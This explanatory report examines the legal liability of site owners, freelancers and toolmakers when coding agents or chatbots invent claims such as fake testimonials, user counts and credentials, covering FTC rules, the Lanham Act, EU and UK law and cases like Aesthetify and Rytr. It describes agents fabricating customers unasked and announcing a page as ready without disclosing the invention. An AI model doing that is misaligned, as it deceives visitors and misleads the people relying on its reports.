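The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that any customer was actually misled.

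The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it assumes businesses advertise what they think customers care about. That reasoning is weaker for a page written by an agent, since the owner may never have decided to make the claim. Still, it would be hard to argue that buyers of invoicing software don't care whether anyone else uses it.

In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Edith Jones (2026) explained that the FTC, unlike plaintiffs in traditional lawsuits for fraud and deceit, doesn't need evidence of damage or fraudulent intent to prove deceptive advertising under Section 5. Her court, a regional federal appeals court, still threw out the FTC's order against Intuit over advertisements for "free" tax software, because the agency had decided the case before its own administrative judge. Under that ruling, the FTC has to take such claims to a federal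 court, but what it has to prove stays the same.

The law firm Cooley notes in *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) that state attorneys general also have broad powers under their own states' versions of the Act.

Section 5 also applies to claims made to businesses. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Seek Capital, LLC et al* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California applied the usual test to claims that a financing company had made to new and aspiring owners of small businesses. It also rejected the argument that the company had explained the real terms to customers later. A seller breaks the law if it uses a false claim to get the first contact with a buyer, even if the buyer learns the truth before signing. A landing page is usually the first contact, so an accurate sentence in the terms of service wouldn't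 make a false claim on that page lawful.

### Evidence before publication

Section 5 also covers claims that nobody has shown to be false. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the advertiser has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on it less if they knew there were none.

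The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that support.

This doctrine, called substantiation, resembles this report's definition of fabrication, because a guess that turns out to be right still breaks the rule. Suppose the invoicing tool's owner publishes "99.99% uptime" in January with no logs, and by December the service has been down for only 40 minutes. The claim was true, but the owner had no basis for it in January, and the later logs don't undo the violation. Those logs could still help the owner, since the FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that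 has proved true.

### The rule on fake reviews and testimonials

A more specific rule, 16 CFR Part 465, also covers invented customers. It took effect in October 2024, and the FTC attached the full text to a *Warning Letter* (2025) for companies it suspected of breaking the rule. A testimonial breaks the rule if it materially misrepresents that the person exists, that they used the product, or what their experience with it was, and Sarah Chen's testimonial misrepresents all three.

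The rule treats making a testimonial differently from spreading one, and fines have a separate requirement that comes from the Act itself.

| What the FTC wants to establish | What the business must have known |
|---|---|
| It wrote, created or sold a fake testimonial | The rule has no knowledge requirement |
| It disseminated a fake testimonial about its own product | It knew, or should have known, that the testimonial was fake |
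| It should pay a civil penalty for either | It actually knew that the act was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew |

The letter's summary of the rule is loosely worded, and readers could think "knew or should have known" also applies to creating testimonials. But the rule's paragraph on writing, creating or selling testimonials doesn't contain that phrase.

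FTC staff explain in their guidance that the rule exempts a retailer that simply displays the reviews its customers submit. They also say that testimonials are advertising, so a business that puts them on its own site is disseminating them and can't avoid the rule by describing the site as just a host for other people's opinions. Staff also confirm that the rule gives private individuals no right to sue.

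The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the online federal regulations (eCFR, 2025). Such amounts normally rise with inflation every year, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to the Federal Maritime Commission (2026), which kept its own penalties at the 2025 level.

The Mayasura page had six invented testimonials. If a court counted each one as a violation, a business with that many could face a penalty of up to $318,528. Actual penalties could be far lower. In its reasons for the rule, the FTC (2024) acknowledged that courts decide how to count violations and must weigh other factors set by law before choosing an amount.

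### Lawsuits by competitors

A rival company can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Section 43(a) covers false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising about a product's nature, characteristics or qualities. The company has to show that the statement is material and has harmed, or is likely to harm, the company's sales or reputation. It doesn't have to show intent, though a court can award more money if the falsehood was deliberate. Customers can't sue under this section.

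A competitor that sues generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win just by showing that the advertiser had no evidence for it. A competitor could easily disprove "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" after getting access to the tool's account records through the lawsuit. It might have more trouble showing harm, because a tool without customers hasn't yet taken any from competitors.

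### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states implement in their own laws, also bans misleading claims regardless of intent. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop making such claims without proof of intention or negligence. They can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat it as inaccurate if the trader has none. This has much the same effect as the American substantiation doctrine.

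The directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Since 2022, the list has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product. Older entries ban displaying a quality mark without authorization and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar blacklist that includes fake reviews. Its consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. A review is fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. Anyone who publishes reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out, and failing to do so can itself be a violation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide cases without going to court first and can fine a business up to £300,000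 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA therefore has more direct power than the FTC has under the Intuit ruling.

Both laws protect consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their work, so they are a poor fit for the invoicing page, which is meant for teams and freelancers buying a tool for their business. Separate European and British rules on misleading advertising protect business buyers, but they don't include the blacklists. The fitness coach's site from Replit's demonstration, with its "500+ women" and invented quotations, would clearly fall under the consumer laws if a real coach published it in Europe.

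### The invoicing page, claim by claim

Under American law, the owner of the invoicing tool would be at risk from four of the page's claims even without having read them.

| Claim | Main federal rules | Risky if the owner never read it? | Federal fine for a first violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" | Section 5, Lanham Act | Yes | Normally no |
| "99.99% uptime" | Section 5, Lanham Act | Yes | Normally no |
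| "SOC 2 compliant" | Section 5, Lanham Act | Yes | Normally no |
| Sarah Chen's testimonial | Section 5, Lanham Act, reviews rule | Yes | Yes, with the required knowledge |
| "The most delightful invoicing" | Usually none | No | No |

The testimonial stands out because breaking a specific rule, such as the one on reviews, can lead to a fine for a first violation. Section 5 alone doesn't normally allow that. The FTC can seek an order to stop, and a business that breaks the order can then face fines.

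The user count is the simplest case because it is an express claim about a number, and the owner has no user accounts to support it. Invented customer logos would be equally deceptive, but they would probably fall outside the reviews rule, because the FTC limited testimonials to those from individual people and excluded endorsements by companies.

When reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Calling the uptime figure a target therefore doesn't protect the owner if reasonable customers could read it as a record of past performance. A new service with a month of clean logs would be in a better position, but still a risky one, because a month is thin evidence for a claim that most buyers would read as long-term.

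"SOC 2 compliant" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean only that the tool follows the SOC 2 criteria, or also that an auditor has issued a report. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and business customers who know the term are likely to expect an auditor's report even if the page never mentions an audit. If the page implies that a report exists, the owner needs to have one, and good security practices would not be enough.

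Even if Sarah Chen were real and had sincerely written that the tool cut her billing time by 80%, the owner would still need evidence for the 80%, because an advertiser can't use a customer's words to make a claim that it couldn't support if it made the claim directly. The owner might also argue that, because she used the product at work, her testimonial is a company's endorsement and therefore outside the reviews rule. That argument is unlikely to succeed when a named person is quoted describing her own results.

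The FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims or exaggerations that ordinary customers don't take seriously, so the line about delightful invoicing is safe on its own. The claims around it could change that, however. The FTC once rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase made the seller's other, grossly exaggerated claims more believable. "Delightful" adds much less credibility to a claim about uptime than "miracle" did to one about reception. A phrase like "the invoicing tool everyone trusts" would be riskier beside a false customer count.

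Small print is unlikely to fix an invented claim. Even if a footnote describes the testimonials as "illustrative", the top of the page still shows a named customer with a specific result, and many visitors will read no further. The FTC wrote in its discussion of paid reviews that "No disclosure can adequately cure a false review."

### "The AI wrote it"

The owner can't defend against a Section 5 claim by saying that an AI wrote the text, because the violation doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. The owner needed a reasonable basis for the customer count before publishing it, and an agent's output isn't evidence that the customers exist.

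Under the reviews rule, the defence raises the harder question of whether the owner created the testimonial or only disseminated it. The rule doesn't mention AI agents. The closest guidance is the FTC's answer to a commenter who worried that a business could have one person dictate a fake review and another write it down, then argue that the business itself had created nothing. The FTC replied that a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review is creating it. An owner who pays for a coding agent and tells it to build a landing page is in a similar position, but with the important difference that the owner may not have asked for a testimonial or known about it.

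If a court saw the agent as more like an outside supplier, the owner would be liable only for disseminating a testimonial that they should have known was fake. The owner of the invoicing tool would probably still lose, because anyone who knows that a product has no customers has reason to doubt every testimonial for it. Not reading the page is a weak excuse, because liability depends on what the owner should have known.

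A more sympathetic owner would have 3,000 real customers and a file of 20 genuine testimonials. The owner tells the agent to use only those, but it adds a similar one that it made up. The owner reads the page, doesn't recognize every name and sees nothing odd. The FTC accepts that a company should not be liable for disseminating a false testimonial if it had no reason to be suspicious. It also wrote that lacking a programme for checking endorsements would not by itself make a company liable. This owner therefore has a good defence against a claim of disseminating a false testimonial, and a stronger one against a fine.

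The defence is still incomplete. The twenty-first testimonial deceives visitors as much as any other, so the FTC could seek an order under Section 5. A court that considered the owner its creator could also find a violation of the reviews rule, even if the owner didn't know the testimonial was fake. In the comparable case of a "rogue employee" who arranges fake reviews to help the business, the FTC says the employer's responsibility depends on the facts, particularly whether it paid attention to red flags. Developers have published accounts of agents inventing customers, so a court might decide that an owner who uses an agent to write testimonials has reason to check them.

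The owner also loses this defence once a visitor complains or a regulator writes, because the owner then knows about the problem. In its warning letter, the FTC tells companies to stop any violations immediately, remove problematic testimonials where necessary, and reply with their plans within five business days. An owner who leaves Sarah Chen's testimonial on the page after such a notice has the knowledge required for a fine.

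More than one business can be responsible for the same page. Web agencies and freelance developers sell services, so they count as businesses under the reviews rule. FTC staff confirm that advertising agencies can be liable for writing or creating fake testimonials. A freelancer who delivers a client's site with a fake testimonial from "Sarah Chen" could therefore be liable for creating it, and the client could be liable for publishing it. Whether the company that makes the coding agent could also be liable depends more on decided cases.

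### Customers who could not have used the product

In August 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, addressed fake customers that have a face and a voice. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes an NAD vice-president's view that an avatar or virtual persona, by its nature, cannot have used a product or experienced its benefits. The article followed a *New York Times* report on hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements on social media.

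FTC staff are more permissive about AI avatars than NAD. The reviews rule doesn't generally ban them, and an avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. When an avatar reads out a real customer's words, the ad is misleading on NAD's reasoning if the avatar appears to describe its own experience. The reviews rule may allow the same ad, though FTC staff warn that it could still be deceptive under the FTC Act.

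That difference doesn't exist for an invented customer like Sarah Chen, because her words don't come from a real customer. NAD's opinion is not law, and the FTC has said that it does not necessarily defer to self-regulators. But the reasoning is easy to apply to a landing page, since no one can report what a product was like if it has never been used.

### Projects that sell nothing

Many coding agents write for open-source projects that give their software away, and much of the law described above may not apply to those projects. The reviews rule applies to a "business", defined as an individual, partnership, corporation or other commercial entity that sells products or services, so a hobbyist who publishes a free tool with invented testimonials is probably not covered. European and British consumer laws are similarly limited to traders acting for purposes related to their business.

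Section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce", which doesn't require a sale. A company that releases free software to attract customers for a paid version is plainly engaged in commerce, and its README is part of the sales effort. A developer who accepts donations or uses the project to find consulting work is harder to classify. The Lanham Act's false advertising provision covers only commercial advertising or promotion, and a volunteer's README may not qualify, even if it includes an invented score for a rival's product.

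A false benchmark in a volunteer project can therefore fall outside advertising law even when a company relies on it to choose software. The project's legal position can change without any edit to the claims. If the maintainer of a free tool starts selling a hosted version and links to it from the old landing page, testimonials that an agent invented a year earlier become advertising for a paid product.

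## How have disputes over AI-generated claims been decided?

As of December 2026, no published court ruling or enforcement action appears to concern false claims that a coding agent invented for a website or document. A regulator can act on a false claim without finding out who wrote it, so an agent may have written some of the claims in earlier cases unnoticed. The closest rulings concern chatbots that gave customers false information on company websites. In the two best-known cases, one in Canada and one in Germany, the company lost.

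### Chatbots that misinformed customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's real policy, on a page the chatbot's answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

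Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. An owner who publishes an invented customer count and corrects it on another page would face the same objection. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt could show exactly how much the false answer had cost him. A visitor who subscribed to the invoicing tool because of Sarah Chen's testimonial might find it harder to show a specific loss.

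The German case is a better match because the chatbot invented credentials that made the business look good. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Both are doctors, but neither is a specialist. In April 2025, Aesthetify's chatbot answered three questions by giving the men three specialist titles, two of which do not exist, and offered an appointment each time. The rest of the website had never described them as specialists.

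After the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then had a developer instruct the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and add a filter to block the German word for "specialist". But the company refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, so the association went to court. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all the company's main defences in May 2026.

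| Aesthetify's defence | The court's response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it would answer | The company chose to use it and had enough control over it, as the easy repair showed |
| An outside firm built it, using only accurate text from the website | The company answers for its contractor |
| Nobody could have foreseen the false answers | Liability didn't depend on that, and patients were likely to ask about qualifications anyway |
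| Visitors know that AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles | Many people put particular trust in a computer's answer |

On the first defence, the court relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. No human decided what went into each contract, but the business was still acting through its software. The Hamm court saw no important legal difference between that program and a chatbot, even though nobody can trace how the chatbot arrives at an answer.

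The court banned Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

If the ruling stands, its reasoning applies even more strongly to a landing page, because the owner can read its fixed text before publishing it, whereas Aesthetify could not have read in advance every new answer its chatbot wrote. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, takes the ruling to mean that a company is liable even if it trained the chatbot only on accurate data. On that reading, the owner of the invoicing tool couldn't escape liability by showing that the repository contained nothing false.

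The case is only a limited guide to other disputes. The association sought an order to stop, which did not require proof that Aesthetify was at fault. The court applied the strict standards of the health sector when it considered whether the company should have foreseen the problem, so a seller of invoicing software might be treated more leniently. The court also did not decide whether a company is liable when a visitor's leading question provokes a false answer, but that issue doesn't arise with a landing page, where visitors don't ask questions.

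DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content. A landing page is already static content, so its owner could do better than Air Canada or Aesthetify only by persuading a court to treat a published page more leniently than a live conversation.

### Advertisements that no employee wrote

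British advertising rulings come closer to the situation of an owner who never asked for a particular line. *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, a ruling by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), concerned an online pharmacy's advertisement with the headline "Weight Loss Injections". British rules forbid advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. Phlo said that a Google tool had generated the headline automatically from a user's search term. The company had withdrawn the advertisements before the investigation started.

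The ASA banned them anyway, as Marketing Beat's *ASA investigates series of weight loss drug ads* reports. Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry* concludes from this and similar rulings that the advertiser has primary responsibility even when software assembles the advertisement. The ASA objected to Phlo's headline because it promoted a medicine, not because it was false. But the company's explanation, which did not prevent a ban, was much the same as the one an owner would give for Sarah Chen.

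In another ASA case, *Person(s) Unknown*, the regulator examined a shop called Henry's Boots, whose website showed AI-generated pictures of a craftsman and described the boots as handmade. The ASA understood that Henry was not a real person. It saw no evidence that he had made the boots, that the shop was closing down, or that the advertised lifetime guarantee existed. Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA found the advertisements misleading.

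The website gave no geographical address, so the ASA could only list the advertiser as unknown in the ruling's title. Even when a regulator can easily show that a page's invented claims break the rules, it may have nobody to enforce the ruling against.

Some businesses try to disclaim AI-generated text in advance. Buntz (2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*) describes a telehealth company whose founder said he had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools to build it. The company warned on its website that AI may have generated some of the material and that it did not guarantee the material's accuracy. In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter about marketing claims that, in the agency's view, falsely implied it had approved or evaluated the company's drugs.

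MEDVi responded that the site belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, but the FDA had addressed the warning letter to MEDVi, whose brand was on the claims and whose products the site was selling. A warning letter is an accusation, not a ruling, and nobody has established that AI wrote the claims. A notice like MEDVi's could even hurt an owner in a dispute over invented claims, because it is evidence that the owner knew the text might be wrong.

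### The FTC's reversal on a review-writing tool

It is much less settled whether the company that makes the tool is also responsible. The main American case involved Rytr, an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive people. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order*, the agency argued that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them.

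The accusation also involved fabrication as this report defines it. According to *FTC Launches "Operation AI Comply" to Combat Deceptive AI Claims*, the FTC alleged that Rytr's reviews contained specific and often material details unrelated to what the user had typed. Rytr settled, and the FTC finalized the settlement in December 2024. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials and required it to file compliance reports for 20 years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for product reviews and testimonials*.

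Two of the FTC's five commissioners had voted against the Rytr case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement order in full. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier of a tool or material can be liable for others' deceptive use of it. The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of them, but a coding agent differs from Rytr in at least one respect if it invents a testimonial without being asked.

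| When a supplier can be liable | The FTC's reason for clearing Rytr | How a coding agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint alleged only that customers might have used the tool to create such material | A closer fit, since the user asked for a page and the agent added the lie |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool could also produce an honest, editable first draft | A poor fit, since coding agents have many honest uses |
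| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews | Depends on what the company knows about that customer |

Ferguson had argued that the FTC's original theory would also condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers. The comparison works for a user who wants a fake review and uses Rytr to write it faster. It works less well for Sarah Chen, because the coding agent invented a satisfied customer the page's author had never thought of, and a pencil can't do that.

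The toolmaker's best defense is that a page written by its agent is only a draft until the developer publishes it. The FTC took a similar view of the reviews Rytr generated, which a real customer could correct before posting. This defense is weaker when the same service turns a one-line prompt into a live site without requiring anyone to read the text. Even then, a regulator would have to overcome the FTC's reluctance to treat a tool's output as the toolmaker's own marketing.

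The FTC also withdrew its second accusation, that offering the feature was an unfair practice. It decided that the complaint had not shown that substantial injury to consumers was likely and had ignored the tool's benefits. It added that the settlement burdened AI innovation, and that the Trump administration had told agencies to avoid such burdens.

Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) reads the reversal as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. The reversal makes an FTC case against the maker of a coding agent unlikely for now, but it is a weak precedent because no court decided whether Rytr had broken the law, and a future commission could return to the earlier view. A complaint would also avoid some of the gaps the FTC identified if it had evidence that an agent had invented testimonials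 and that they had misled buyers on a live site.

### When the AI company is accused of defamation

Defamation suits test whether an AI company is responsible for false statements its model generates. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun rights group and it falsely said Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

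The judge found that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and other signs that the answer was unreliable. The journalist quickly found out that it was false and didn't publish it. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him.

If a developer sued a toolmaker over an invented testimonial, the toolmaker would probably make the same argument about warnings. But visitors to the developer's website never see those warnings, so *Walters* is very little help to people who publish an agent's output, though it is some help to the companies that make agents.

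*Wolf River Electric v. Google* involves a more public statement. Wolf River, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike Walters, the company says it lost customers as a result. By late 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

German courts have been readier to blame the AI company. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for AI Overviews containing false statements about businesses. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as search results, so Google couldn't rely on the EU's legal protection for companies that host other people's material. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the overviews had falsely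 linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision.

A Hamburg court similarly held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for the chatbot's false statement that a German association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The court's reason was that the statement was accessible to the public.

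In both German cases, the AI company itself showed the false statement to the public. The maker of a coding agent usually gives the text to a developer, who publishes it under another name. Some website builders, however, both generate the text and host the page. If such a company's agent invents a testimonial, a court that followed the Munich reasoning might not treat the company as a mere host. The company could reply that a customer chose to publish the page, whereas nobody outside Google decides to publish an AI Overview. None of these courts had to resolve that question.

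Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American website hosts and other online services strong protection from liability, generally covering content that others provide. *Large Libel Models* argues that this protection doesn't cover a company whose AI program creates a false accusation that was not in its source text, because the company has contributed materially to what makes the statement unlawful. The same argument would apply to an invented customer. But even without Section 230's protection, a toolmaker would be liable only if it had broken some other law. That law is unlikely to be defamation, because Sarah Chen, unlike Walters, is invented and has no reputation to damage.

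### False claims about AI products

The FTC has been tougher on companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. Although AI didn't necessarily write the claims in these cases, they show how the agency treats capability claims made without evidence.

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in early 2025.

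Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC reported that independent tests on general text found it only 53% accurate. The company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues*. In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that prohibits Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

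A coding agent could easily make Workado's mistake in a README. Suppose an agent tests the invoicing tool on ten sample invoices in US dollars and then writes that it "calculates tax correctly in every country". The ten tests support a much narrower claim. As in Workado's case, the owner would need evidence that matched the conditions in which customers would use the product.

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under Ferguson, including against companies that sell to other businesses. In an action against the media company CMG, the proposed orders would forbid misrepresentations about the qualities of its marketing services (DLA Piper, 2026). In a complaint against a home repair business, the FTC also sought civil penalties over invented local companies and allegedly fabricated reviews. The Rytr reversal therefore gives toolmakers some relief, but it gives no comparable relief to the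 owner of a page with invented claims.

### Who pays when several businesses were involved

A client, a freelancer and a toolmaker can agree on who will bear the cost of a false claim, but their agreement doesn't bind regulators or visitors. Aesthetify had hired an outside firm to build its chatbot and still lost. Whether it could recover anything from that firm would depend largely on their contract.

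In one Australian dispute, a government client recovered part of a consultant's fee without suing. Deloitte had charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 to review a welfare compliance system. After the department published the report in 2025, an academic found citations of nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

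The department maintained that the report's main findings still stood, which may explain why a partial refund was enough. No court ruled on the dispute, so it sets no legal rule about AI errors. It does suggest that a client can expect a supplier to take responsibility for its work, at least if the supplier is a large firm with a reputation to protect. Clients have less leverage over a freelancer hired for a weekend.

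Clients often ask suppliers for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, while suppliers often ask for a cap on what they can owe. Suppose a freelancer builds the invoicing tool's landing page for $2,000, under a contract that limits liability to the fee. If a court fined the owner the maximum of $53,088 for Sarah Chen's testimonial, the owner could recover at most $2,000 from the freelancer. Without the cap, the owner could claim the whole fine only if the contract and local law allowed the owner to pass it on, and even then the freelancer might not have the money.

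An indemnity's wording matters as much as its amount. A freelancer may promise to cover claims arising from "the developer's work" and then argue that the owner approved the page or asked for something to make the product look established. A fair contract would leave the loss with the owner if the owner supplied a false customer count. If the freelancer's agent invented the count, the freelancer was better placed to prevent it, because only the freelancer could see what the agent had been told.

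Recovering money from the toolmaker is usually harder still. In their terms of service, toolmakers commonly warn that output may be inaccurate, tell users to check it, and limit damages to a small sum or to recent fees. With a cap of one year's fees, a developer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Some AI companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but these promises generally don't cover false advertising. Business customers may even have to indemnify the toolmaker against claims arising from their use of the output.

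These terms apply between the toolmaker and its customer. A competitor that loses sales because of an invented benchmark never agreed to them, so the cap would not limit its claim. The competitor would still have to show that the toolmaker, not just the site owner, broke the law.

Standard general liability insurance in the United States covers some advertising injuries, such as disparaging a competitor's product, but usually excludes losses caused by the insured company's own product falling short of its advertising. Such a policy might cover a dispute over an invented poor score for a rival's product, but not one over a false claim of "99.99% uptime". Web agencies and freelancers often buy professional liability insurance for mistakes in their work, which suits these cases better but may exclude fines and deliberate deception.

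Insurers have also begun to exclude AI specifically. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a broader one also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies.

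A policy with such an exclusion might not cover a business for a mistake made by AI, even if it would cover the same mistake by a human copywriter. If the exclusion depends only on whether AI produced the text, the business could lose its cover because a freelancer it hired used a coding agent without mentioning it.

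## What reduces invention while the page is being drafted?

The owner of the invoicing tool usually suffers the consequences of an invented claim, and so gains the most if the agent never writes one. AI companies publish honesty rules for their models, and those rules weigh against adding a testimonial that nobody requested. A developer can also make such testimonials less likely by adding a few sentences to the prompt, although there is little direct evidence on how well this works for landing pages.

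### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person statement that something is true. An assertion is performative if both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay knows the model is arguing a case, so the model isn't lying even if it disagrees with the essay.

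A landing page also seems performative, since the developer asked for sales copy. That reasoning works for a phrase like "the most delightful invoicing" but less well for an invented person like Sarah Chen, because visitors don't know she is made up, and a developer who asked only for a page may not notice her.

Even if Sarah Chen's testimonial counts as performative, Anthropic's principles on avoiding harm still apply. The honesty principles cover only the model's own assertions, and Anthropic treats deceiving others as a question of harm. It doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", which include essays and code. It also generally holds output that nobody requested to a higher standard. In its example, a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who follows the client's instructions. By the same reasoning, an agent that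 adds Sarah Chen's testimonial unasked does worse than one that writes it on request.

The honesty principles do apply to the message telling the user the page is ready. Claude should not create false impressions, even through selective emphasis. An agent comes close to breaking that rule if it describes the new testimonials section without mentioning that it invented the customers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers visitors more directly, with a default rule against misleading "the user, developer, or third parties". Users can override this rule, but only explicitly. "Build a professional landing page" may imply testimonials, but it doesn't explicitly ask for false ones. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model makes up government statistics for a satirical article at the user's request, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. Visitors to a landing page, however, expect its customer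 count to be true.

The rule has a gap, however, because it defines lying as making "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withholding information, and a model that fills a testimonial card with probable text may not intend anything. OpenAI's guidance on missing information fits the problem better. Under that guidance, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For example, when a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband, OpenAI prefers that the model ask about shared memories, because a generic card wouldn't help much. A coding agent could similarly ask, "Do you have any customers yet?" OpenAI also wants the model to start work where possible while it waits for an answer, so the agent could build the features section first.

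According to *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request to "show off our happy customers" contains such a premise if the product has none.

Usage policies bind the customer rather than the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists fake reviews as an example of banned deceptive activity. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without mentioning reviews. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) do mention fake reviews and fabricated endorsements, but apply only to merchants in its shopping features. These bans apply more readily to a founder who asks for fake customers than to an owner who never did, since Anthropic's wording covers fake personas that someone creates "in order to mislead people".

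Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models with their developers' specifications, notes that significant gaps remain. One of its examples is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

### Telling the agent that there are no users

After cleaning up the Mayasura page, 0x41414141 wrote an instruction that should have been given before the page was drafted. It states that the project is new and has no users, forbids social proof, pricing and fake statistics, and allows only real numbers from the code.

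Telling the agent that there are no customers should help, because it is then more likely to leave out the testimonials section when it plans the page, before there are any empty fields to fill.

0x41414141 believes the instruction would have made the whole clean-up unnecessary, but did not test it. Results from Liang and colleagues' simulated shop roughly indicate how much information alone helps. After RLHF, their chatbot still claimed that a product had a feature in about two-thirds of cases where the table showed the feature was missing, though it made the claim more often when the table didn't specify. The comparison varied only the table, so it doesn't show how much an explicit ban would add, and current agents follow instructions better than that small model did.

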